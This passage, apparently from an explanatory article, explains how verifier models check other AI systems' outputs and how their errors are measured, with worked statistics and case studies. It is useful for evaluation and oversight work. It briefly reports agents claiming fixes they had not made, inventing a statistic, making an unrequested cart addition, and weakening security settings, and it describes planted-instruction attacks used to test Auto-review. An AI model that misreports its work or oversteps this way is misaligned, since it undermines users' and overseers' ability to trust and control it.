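# Verifier models that check another model's outputs in place of human auditors

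## What a verifier model does and how its errors are counted

A verifier model is an AI system that checks the output of another AI system, called the producer, and decides whether to accept it. The output may be an answer to a question, a long research report, a mathematical proof, or a list of commands to run on someone's computer. People used to do this checking. Subject experts read reports, programmers reviewed code, and users clicked "approve" before an agent (a model that acts through software tools) took an important action.

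Some verifiers judge an output as a whole, while others check each claim in it, meaning each statement that can be true or false. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, describes a grading model with web access that picked out the claims in ChatGPT's answers and marked the false ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it may act freely. When Codex needs to run a command outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request, which the user previously had to do.

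### Why models are taking over the checking

Verifier models are used in place of human auditors mainly to save time. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied reports by "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long syntheses of the literature. One difficult claim could take hours to settle, and one report could hold hundreds of claims. The team had its experts judge only about 40 claims from each report, but a collection of 944 claims still took more than 400 expert-hours. At the outside experts' pay of about $30 an hour, that is more than $12 a claim, compared with $1.16 for the team's own verifier running on GPT-4.1. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because their hours include several rounds of re-examination, and it doesn't account for accuracy.

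More money would not fully solve the shortage, because expertise turned out to be very narrow. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level annotators to check reports from a neighbouring part of their own field. For example, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models would get a report on retrieval, where a model looks up documents before it answers. The annotators often worked more slowly and made more errors. Adding a second annotator was of limited help, because when the topic was slightly outside the second annotator's specialty, they tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement but not correctness. Annotators also lost focus over long sessions.

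In programming, the problem is the volume of code to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a program) every day. The human check that a verifier replaces is also not always careful. Users who must approve every action an agent takes get tired of it, and some approve commands they do not understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, the Auto-review team found that a sizable minority of users had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything.

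### Labelling, verifying and adjudicating

The word "check" can refer to three different jobs, and conflating them causes a lot of confusion about how well models or people check things.

A labeller gives an item its verdict for the record, using the claim and whatever sources turn up, with no earlier verdict to consult. That verdict becomes the incumbent label, against which people later score models. A verifier also starts without a verdict, but its task is to decide whether to accept a producer's output. That decision may be wrong, and it can be scored. An adjudicator comes in later, when two verdicts on the same item conflict, and weighs the evidence on each side before ruling for one of them.

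A person or a model can do any of these jobs, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. In the DeepFact study, specialists labelled claims, AI agents verified the same claims, and the specialists then adjudicated the disagreements. The specialists were far more accurate as adjudicators than as labellers. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the same project, offers a plausible reason. A labeller has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment alone, whereas an adjudicator compares two concrete cases.

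Independent human labels and adjudication can give different estimates of a verifier's accuracy. OpenAI had people independently judge the claims that its GPT-5 grading model had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Treating the human labels as the truth would put the grader's accuracy at 75%. But OpenAI also adjudicated the disagreements by inspecting them, and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened, so the grader's true accuracy is unknown, though 75% is probably too low.

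Anyone who wants to use a verifier must choose a design that suits the output, find out how well it works, and decide when its verdict can override an existing human label. All three steps require an agreed way of counting errors.

### The error measures

Evaluators count a verifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with a reference standard, a set of items with expert-adjudicated verdicts that are treated as the truth. Suppose a research system makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and a verifier rejects 90 of the wrong claims and 45 correct ones.

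| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong claims | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Taking "correct output" as the positive class, the measures are:

- Sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts: 855 of 900, or 95%. The other 5% is the false rejection rate.
- Specificity, the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier rejects: 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10% is the false acceptance rate.
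- Precision of flags, the share of rejections that are right: 90 of 135, or two thirds.
- Raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the reference standard: 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%.

The verifier accepts ten false claims, about 1.2% of the 865 it accepts. One claim in ten was wrong in the original report, so reading only the accepted claims is much safer. The verifier also rejects 45 correct claims, which a person must recover or the reader must do without.

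Sensitivity and specificity need to be reported separately because verifiers differ in which kind of error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based program that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of the correct ones and accepted no wrong ones. A language model given the same task rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Test suites for code mostly err by accepting faulty programs. Checkers of the same type can still err in different directions. One model-based scorer in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

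Papers differ in which class they call positive. For Gupta and Joshi, as in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers that look for invented references in scientific papers, and it counts an invented reference as the positive class. A false positive there is a genuine reference that the verifier flags, which is a false rejection in the terms above. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who confuses them will get a verifier's strengths and weaknesses backwards.

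"Precision" and "recall" carry the same risk. Huang and colleagues give both for the class of supported claims. Their recall is sensitivity, but their precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, which has little to do with the share of flags that are correct. In the worked example, their precision would be 98.8% (855 of 865), even though a third of the flags are false alarms. A verifier can also reach high recall by accepting most claims, whether or not they are supported. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team tested as a verifier, had a recall of 98.9%, but its precision of 66.7% and accuracy of 69.1% imply that it also accepted about three quarters of the unsupported claims.

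### Agreement beyond chance

A verifier that accepted all 1,000 claims without reading them would reach 90% raw agreement, so 94.5% is less impressive than it sounds. Choi and colleagues warn about this problem, and one of their results illustrates it. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers to the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

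Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. As *Beyond kappa* sets it out, one works out how often two raters would agree if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, and asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the reference standard marks 90% of claims correct and the verifier accepts 86.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would be favourable 0.90 × 0.865 = 77.85% of the time and both unfavourable 0.10 × 0.135 = 1.35% of the time, so the expected agreement is 79.2%. Kappa is then (0.945 − 0.792) ÷ (1 − 0.792), or about 0.74. The verifier that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

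### The effect of the base rate

The precision of a verifier's flags falls when errors are rarer. In the example so far, one claim in ten was wrong, and 67% of flags were real errors. The verifier accepts 95% of correct claims (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of wrong ones (its specificity). If it checks 1,000 claims of which only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of the wrong claims and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flags, or 15%, are then real errors.

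The table gives the same calculation for four base rates, the base rate being the share of outputs that are wrong.

| Wrong claims in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors missed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 280 | 87% | 27 | 93.7% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 135 | 67% | 10 | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 45 | 88 | 46% | 4 or 5 | 94.8% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 59 | 15% | 1 | 95.0% | 0.25 |

The top row is close to what Huang and colleagues found in practice, where 27% of test claims were unsupported, excluding the errors they had planted. The row with 45 wrong claims matches GPT-5's reasoning model in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of that model's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Switching the example verifier from checking GPT-4o to checking the newer model would cut the precision of its flags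 from 73% to 46%, because the newer model makes fewer wrong claims.

The error rates may also shift. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the producer got stronger. The table assumes fixed rates, so if anything it is too optimistic.

A short formula shows what drives the precision of flags:

odds that a flag is right = (wrong outputs ÷ correct outputs) × (specificity ÷ false rejection rate)

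For the example verifier, the last ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The odds that a flagged claim is wrong are therefore 2 to 1 with 100 wrong claims and 900 correct ones, and 2 to 11 with 10 wrong and 990 correct. The builder controls only the ratio, and at low base rates the quickest way to raise it is to cut false rejections. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a verifier that catches 90% of them must keep its false rejection rate under about 1.8% for at least half its flags to be right.

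Real citation checkers perform far worse than that. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of invented references in conference submissions. At that rate, about one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best independent verifiers they tested would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the invented references but also flagged 70% of the genuine ones. It was therefore only 1.3 times as likely to flag an invented reference as a genuine one, which is not much better than flagging at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, about 16%, but missed more than half of the invented references, so precision alone is also a poor guide.

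How much precision matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Trębacz and colleagues tuned OpenAI's code reviewer to make fewer comments that were more likely to be right, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They calculate a finding's expected value as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose checking a flag takes one unit of effort and a false alarm does one further unit of harm. With 100 wrong claims in 1,000, a flag breaks even when a real catch prevents 2 units of loss. With 10 wrong claims, a real catch has to prevent 12.

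Kappa also changes with the base rate. In the table it falls from 0.84 to 0.25 while raw agreement rises slightly. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common or one rater strongly favours one verdict, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that kappa is higher when the categories are evenly balanced. Kappas from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

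Test sets often have a different base rate from real use because their builders seek out errors. For the factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company chose conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and it warns that error rates there should be much higher than in ordinary traffic. A high error rate in the test set can make a verifier that flags freely look better than it would in real use. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) compares checkers on a panel mostly of deliberately broken optimization models. A judge built on the language model Qwen caught 87.1% of the broken ones but also flagged 53.3% of the sound ones. A battery of tests caught only 47.7% of the broken ones but flagged none of the sound ones. The judge had the higher F1 score, 0.82 to 0.65, but F1 combines precision and recall and so depends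 on the base rate. The battery had the higher Youden index, 0.48 to 0.34, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and does not depend on the base rate.

When errors are very rare, live use can leave one of the two error rates almost unmeasured. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, in which Auto-review checked 720 and denied 7. Even if all 7 denials were mistakes, the verifier wrongly stopped only about 1% of the actions it reviewed. The 713 approvals provide almost no information about false acceptance, since a verifier that approved everything would have produced nearly the same record. To measure false acceptance, the team had to create dangerous cases. Auto-review denied 99.3% of the synthetic attacks in which planted instructions tried to make the agent run foreign code, leak secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of the cases in which the agent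 overstepped on its own, for instance by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.

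## Verifiers that gather evidence about claims and agents' actions

The most important choice in designing a verifier is what it is allowed to examine. A verifier that reads only an agent's final message must rely almost entirely on the agent's own account of its work, and agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, measured how much difference evidence makes when a language model judges an agent's work. They built 281 tasks from real sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. In one condition, the judging model saw the task, the scoring criteria and the agent's final output. In the other, it also saw summaries of the agent's tool use, data about the run, reconstructed evidence about the task, and the results of the benchmark's own programmed checks. People sorted the same cases into done,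 partly done, failed, unclear and missing.

| | Final output only | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the human | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.128 | 0.748 |
| Unfinished work accepted as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Finished work not recognised as done | 64.9% | 12.3% |
| Violations missed | 29.7% | 11.4% |

The output-only judge's most common mistake was failing to recognise finished work, perhaps because a final message often contains nothing to confirm that the work was done. The comparison somewhat favours the full-evidence auditor, because it could read the results of the programmed checks, which are themselves a verifier. Part of its improvement may therefore come from copying another verifier's answer, and Lv and colleagues do not separate this from the rest of the improvement.

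In one of their tasks, an agent had to stop a program from leaking login tokens in an error message. In some failed runs, the agent ended with a plausible summary saying it had fixed the leak, but nobody could have told from the summary that the edited file had lost functions the login system needed.

For written claims, the equivalent choice is which sources the verifier may consult. Many checkers look only at whether the cited source backs the claim. Huang and colleagues object that this skips every claim without a citation and passes claims whose cited source is outdated or cherry-picked. Their verifier therefore searches the wider literature. Some claims also depend on private material, which a verifier with only web access could not check. The fact-checking agent in *MiroEval* (2026) can query the files that a user uploaded with a research request.

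### Claim checkers that read search snippets

Older automatic fact-checkers, such as SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE, judge "atomic" facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. For example, a sentence saying that a 2023 trial of 400 patients found a drug effective would yield separate facts about the date, the number of patients and the result. The checker searches the web for each fact, reads the short extracts (snippets) that the search engine returns, and decides whether they support the fact.

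The pipelines differ mainly in how they search:

- SAFE splits the text into atomic facts and issues a series of Google queries for each before it judges.
- VeriScore first discards statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions, and then retrieves and judges in a single pass.
- FIRE chooses at each step between giving a verdict and asking another query, and stops when it is confident. It has no splitting step of its own, so Huang and colleagues added one using GPT-4.1.

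These methods suit simple facts that a single web page states outright, but research reports contain few of those. In one of Huang and colleagues' test items, the original sentence said that a study of 245 Duolingo learners found that grit was one of the factors associated with better listening scores. They altered it to say that grit was the primary factor and that motivation and age had little influence. A snippet saying that the study linked grit to listening would seem to support either version, so a verifier would need the body of the paper to tell which is correct.

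Splitting a sentence into facts also makes it harder for a correct sentence to pass. To compare the systems, Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if none of its facts failed. Suppose a sentence has four correct facts and the checker recognises each with 85% probability. If its mistakes are independent, the sentence passes only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). A verifier that judges the sentence as a unit avoids compounding errors in this way, but it may overlook one wrong detail among several correct ones.

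### DeepFact-Eval

Huang and colleagues' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads documents as a person reviewing the literature might. For each claim it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It plans up to five varied search queries, to cover the relevant documents broadly.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
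4. It asks detailed follow-up questions of each document, to recover facts that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it searches once more. Otherwise it gives a verdict and a written rationale.

Huang and colleagues tested a configuration that allows two rounds of searching and keeps at most 40 sources. It uses about 517,000 input tokens (words or parts of words) to check one claim.

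They compared verifiers on the 621 test claims of DeepFact-Bench, their set of expert-judged claims from research reports. All the systems in the table except the last ran on GPT-4.1. Precision here is the share of accepted claims that were supported.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | False acceptance (derived) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 23% | negligible |
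| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 20% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 41% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 79% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, 10 claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, 5 claims at a time | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% | 38% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 20% | not reported |

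The false acceptance rates do not appear in the paper, but they follow approximately from the other columns. Accuracy, precision and sensitivity together imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported, or 1.59 supported claims for each unsupported one. The rate is then:

false acceptance rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (supported ÷ unsupported)

For DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, that is 0.882 × 0.143 ÷ 0.857 × 1.59, or about 23%.

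Since 61% of the claims were supported, a verifier that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than all three snippet pipelines. The pipelines tend to call a claim unsupported when a search finds nothing, and VeriScore rejected 63% of the supported claims as a result. GPT-Researcher tends to make the opposite mistake of treating a document on the same topic as support. Giving it a larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and slightly lowered its accuracy, to 68.3%. More searching apparently helps little if the verifier does not use precise questions to assess what it finds.

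DeepFact-Eval accepts unsupported claims about as often as VeriScore does, but it is much more useful because it rejects only 12% of good claims. The full GPT-4.1 version still accepts nearly a quarter of unsupported claims.

The grouped versions save money by checking related claims together, so that the claims share searches and documents. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, and the drop in accuracy is modest, at 7.1 points for groups of ten, for less than a fifth of the cost. But while sensitivity hardly changes, the false acceptance rate nearly doubles, from 23% to 44%, so readers get much less protection from false claims.

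DeepFact-Eval's lead warrants caution for two reasons. The less serious is that the claims come from only 15 reports. Huang and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling whole reports, and the lead over GPT-Researcher remained, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 23.3 points. The more serious is that experts revised the test labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments in two of the three rounds of revision, but never saw arguments from SAFE, VeriScore or FIRE. Some of the gap may therefore come from labels being changed to match DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, though its 25-point lead over FIRE is hard to explain that way alone. On three outside datasets, DeepFact-Eval's agreement with the existing labels ranged from 55% to about 85%, and the experts who examined disputed items often agreed with its verdicts.

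A rejection from any of these verifiers is also weaker evidence of an error than it may seem. Huang and colleagues labeled claims "unsupported" both when the literature contradicts them and when it is inconclusive. A true but novel finding would also be labeled "unsupported", because a verifier that searches the literature cannot run an experiment to test it.

### Judging what a computer-use agent did

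Checking an agent that operates a computer raises different problems. The agent clicks and types on websites, leaving a trajectory, which is a record of its actions with a screenshot at each step. The decisive evidence may appear in only one of fifty screenshots. The task may also have been impossible, for example because a shop had sold out or a site required a password.

Two established verifiers use different parts of an agent's record. WebVoyager's evaluator gives a model the agent's final answer and screenshots, up to the last 30, and asks for a verdict. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and bases its verdict on a few of the highest-rated screenshots and the full list of actions. It ignores the final answer, which the agent may have made up.

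Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate design from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, which they call the Universal Verifier. It works as follows:

1. A model writes the scoring criteria from the task alone, before any model has looked at the agent's work.
2. A model scores the agent against the criteria using only the text record of its actions.
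3. Separate calls rate every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots and checks whether the criteria made wrong assumptions about the website.
5. A model scores the criteria again. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot wins.
6. A model looks for side effects, meaning lasting changes that the user did not ask for.
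7. A model decides whether the user's goal was met, and a final analysis locates the errors.

Most of these steps correct a specific failure in earlier versions. When one model call both wrote and applied the criteria, the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. The model also invented requirements. For a task to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify, the early criteria required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but under the improved criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better criteria account for about half of the verifier's total gain in kappa.

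Scoring a run twice, first without screenshots and then with them, helps expose statements the agent invented. In one run, an agent opened a paper whose abstract reported a 2.8% improvement on a captioning measure, then told the user the improvement was 6.2%. A person skimming the record could easily miss that. The search for side effects catches unrequested actions. One agent, asked only to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, put the part in the shopping cart, which criteria written beforehand were unlikely to forbid.

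### Separate scores for process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives two verdicts. The outcome verdict is a yes or no: would a reasonable user consider the task done? It forgives small slips such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested purchase. The process score measures how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

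Some criteria are conditional, and the score counts only those that apply. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or a note that no such flight existed. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing which flights were available, and 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its score was 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a success, so the process narrowly failed. If there had been no direct flight, the seat-price criterion would not have applied, and the score would have been 9 ÷ 9.

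The process and outcome verdicts differ when something outside the agent's control stops it from finishing the task. An agent that finds the right product, meets a login wall and reports it clearly gets full marks for process and a failure for outcome. A company deciding whether to pay for an agent's work cares about the outcome, but a developer looking for faults in the agent needs the process score, because the login wall doesn't lower it.

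### How Rosset and colleagues validated it

The validation used CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labelled trajectories from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and outside annotators supplied by Browserbase labelled the other 106, with at least two annotators for each.

The table gives the outcome results, measured against the human labels. The Universal Verifier's results with GPT-4o and o4-mini come from a separate experiment on the in-house runs.

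| Verifier and model | In-house: false acceptance | In-house: false rejection | In-house: kappa | Browserbase: false acceptance | Browserbase: false rejection | Browserbase: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
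| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| Universal Verifier, o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 | – | – | – |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The standard version, running on GPT-5.2, almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. That is a larger share than WebVoyager's original evaluator rejects on either set.

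The Universal Verifier's advantage comes partly from its architecture and partly from the model it runs on. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage is architectural, because upgrading the older verifiers to GPT-5.2 helped them only modestly. With the same underlying model, the Universal Verifier's kappa is higher in every available comparison, by 0.15 to 0.31 on the in-house runs. But its very low false acceptance rate also depends on the model. On GPT-4o, the same architecture passed 36% of failed runs, so anyone who uses the design with a weaker model should expect it to accept many more failed runs.

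The absolute figures call for more caution because both parts of the test have some flaws. Rosset and colleagues measured the verifier's agreement on the in-house runs after each change they made during development, so its score there is probably a little high. The set is also small, as the published rates imply only about 59 failed runs. Even a verifier that caught all 59 could have an underlying false acceptance rate of up to about 5%.

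The Browserbase figures have a more serious problem, because the table uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Annotators first judged each run without the verdict, then saw it with its criterion scores and said whether they agreed. On the first, blind labels, the Universal Verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and its false rejection rate was 62%, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. So on the Browserbase runs, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other holds only after the people have seen the verifier's verdicts. The false acceptance rate was only 5% even on the blind labels, so that part of the result looks solid.

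Seeing the verifier's output changed 34 of the annotators' outcome judgments, or 16.6%. In 31 of these, the annotator changed a success to a failure, agreeing with the verifier. At least some of the changes were real corrections. One annotator had trusted an agent's search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, then learned from the verifier that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. The same annotator admitted filling gaps in the evidence with background knowledge.

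But the experiment cannot distinguish annotators correcting their mistakes from annotators deferring to the verdicts. That would have required also showing them some wrong verdicts with persuasive reasons, and Rosset and colleagues report no such test. Other validations have the same weakness. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), which audits automatic detectors of agent behaviour, reviewers could see the automatic labels, and for 67 of 90 traces the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement.

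Automatic judges can agree closely with human annotators even when the annotators don't see the judge's scores. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators re-scored 960 agent runs without seeing those scores. They rated 475 of the 480 runs the judge had accepted as full successes, along with 25 of the 480 it had rejected. Kappa was 0.94 after the sample was weighted to match the real mix of accepted and rejected runs. The tasks and agents differ from Browserbase's, so the two kappas can't be used to rank the verifiers, but this one isn't biased by annotators having seen the judge's scores.

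The Universal Verifier reports much lower success rates for current agents than some benchmarks do. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at 90.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own checker, but at 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. The two verifiers tend to err in opposite directions, so the true rates probably lie somewhere in between.

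### An attempt to have an AI design the verifier

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one researcher refined over 32 experiments in three weeks. Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do this refinement. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the code and the general design principles, but blanked out all the prompts. The agent had to raise kappa on the in-house runs without raising false acceptance, and the system undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first was not copying test examples into the prompts.

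The agent finished in about a day and reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with the researcher's 0.7. The paper calls this 70% of expert quality, though the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The researcher's biggest gains came from general ideas drawn from reading many records, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones, while the agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases.

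When the agent started from the researcher's best version, it surpassed the researcher's best result. Its most useful change was to show the final judge the process score and require a specific critical fault before the judge could fail a run that had scored 95% or more. These later gains are hard to measure because identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different runs. One apparent improvement shrank when the agent repeated the measurement. A person or model that tunes a verifier on 140 examples and keeps whatever scores best will keep some changes that scored well by chance.

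### Exploring the application and abstaining

The Universal Verifier examines a recording. A verifier can also inspect the computer the agent used, if it is still available. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that inspects the application after the agent has stopped and may decline to give a verdict.

VeriCUA first explores the computer to find out which programs, folders and databases exist, and then writes its list of requirements. Every mandatory requirement must still come from the user's instruction, and the exploration only shows the verifier where to look, so this order need not conflict with the Universal Verifier's rule of writing criteria before seeing the agent's work. For example, if the user asked the agent to save a note, the requirements are that the note exists and has the right text, and the folder is just a place to search.

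For each unresolved requirement, VeriCUA then chooses whether to look at the screen, read a file or query a database. It cannot change anything on the machine. It uses the agent's statements as leads but never accepts them as proof. In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. Two simpler verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra files in the phone's media storage.

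VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn its findings into a verdict. When it has live access to the machine, it can confirm a requirement with one direct observation of something lasting, such as a saved file. Refuting a requirement takes two separate checks. The run passes if VeriCUA confirms every mandatory requirement and fails if it refutes any of them. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

Sun and colleagues tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using each benchmark's official checker as the reference standard. They compared it with a model that judges from the final screenshot and with a model-written script that inspects the machine.

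| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA: share of runs decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| VeriCUA: accuracy on decided runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| VeriCUA: accuracy, abstentions counted as rejections | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Generated script: accuracy | 82.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Final-screenshot judge: accuracy | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |

VeriCUA's accuracy on decided runs is not directly comparable with the other verifiers' figures, because it excludes the runs VeriCUA could not settle. Counting every abstention as a rejection gives a fairer comparison, and VeriCUA still leads. Its lead on ScienceBoard is more impressive than it looks, because agents succeeded at only 23.7% of those tasks. A verifier that rejected everything would score 76.3%, and the generated script barely beat that. Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors on OSWorld come from mistakes in the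 official checker.

The AndroidWorld percentages are consistent with a set of 74 runs, so we can work out how abstention affected the results. VeriCUA decided 61 runs and got 58 right. All three errors were false acceptances, among 41 failed runs. It abstained on the other 13, of which 9 were failures and 4 were successes. If a person then settled those 13 correctly, the combined system would be right on 71 of 74 runs, or 96%, with human review of fewer than a fifth of them. But that person would not catch the three false acceptances, because VeriCUA did not abstain on those runs. The sample is also small, so three errors in 41 is compatible with an underlying false acceptance rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

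When Sun and colleagues gave the same verifier access to the screen alone, it decided only 45% of the AndroidWorld runs, with the same three false acceptances. This is cleaner evidence for the value of access than the OpenClaw comparison, because the added file and database reads did not contain another verifier's verdict. It also shows a benefit of allowing abstention, since VeriCUA mostly abstained when evidence was missing, whereas a verifier that must always answer would have had to guess.

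Running the verifier several times can reduce how often it abstains. Sun and colleagues kept a verdict if any pass reached one, and abstained if the passes conflicted. On a harder set of AndroidWorld runs, combining the standard passes with one that could also inspect images raised the share of runs that received a verdict to 87%, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Simple majority voting did worse because it counted each abstention as a vote to reject.

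These advantages shrink when VeriCUA has only a recording to work from. It cannot then open a file that no screenshot shows, and in the reported set-up it falls back on a quick initial judgment instead of abstaining, as it did on 23% of recorded web tasks. On 1,019 recordings with human labels, VeriCUA running on Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model and 89.7% for a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Exploration clearly helped Gemini 3 Flash only on the 284 hardest recordings, where it raised accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%, about level with the single call to Opus. VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

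### Choosing between the designs

The type of output narrows the choice of verifier. For claims in research reports, snippet checkers are too weak to rely on, so the practical decision is how much of the documents the verifier should read. For agents, the choice depends on whether the verifier can access the machine. If it can, it can inspect files and databases directly to answer questions that screenshots leave open. If only a recording survives, a single call to a strong model is a sensible first thing to test, and a more elaborate pipeline is worthwhile only if it improves results on the hard cases enough to justify the extra model calls. A typical run of the Universal Verifier took 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate one screenshot each.

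What happens after the verdict also matters. The table applies in-house error rates from Rosset and colleagues to a hypothetical agent that attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at exactly half. The middle row uses the 12% false acceptance and 14% false rejection rates from an experiment in which GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria and GPT-5.1 did the scoring.

| Verifier | Runs accepted | Failures among them | Apparent success rate |
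|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 345 | 5 | 34.5% |
| Universal Verifier, scored by GPT-5.1 | 490 | 60 | 49.0% |
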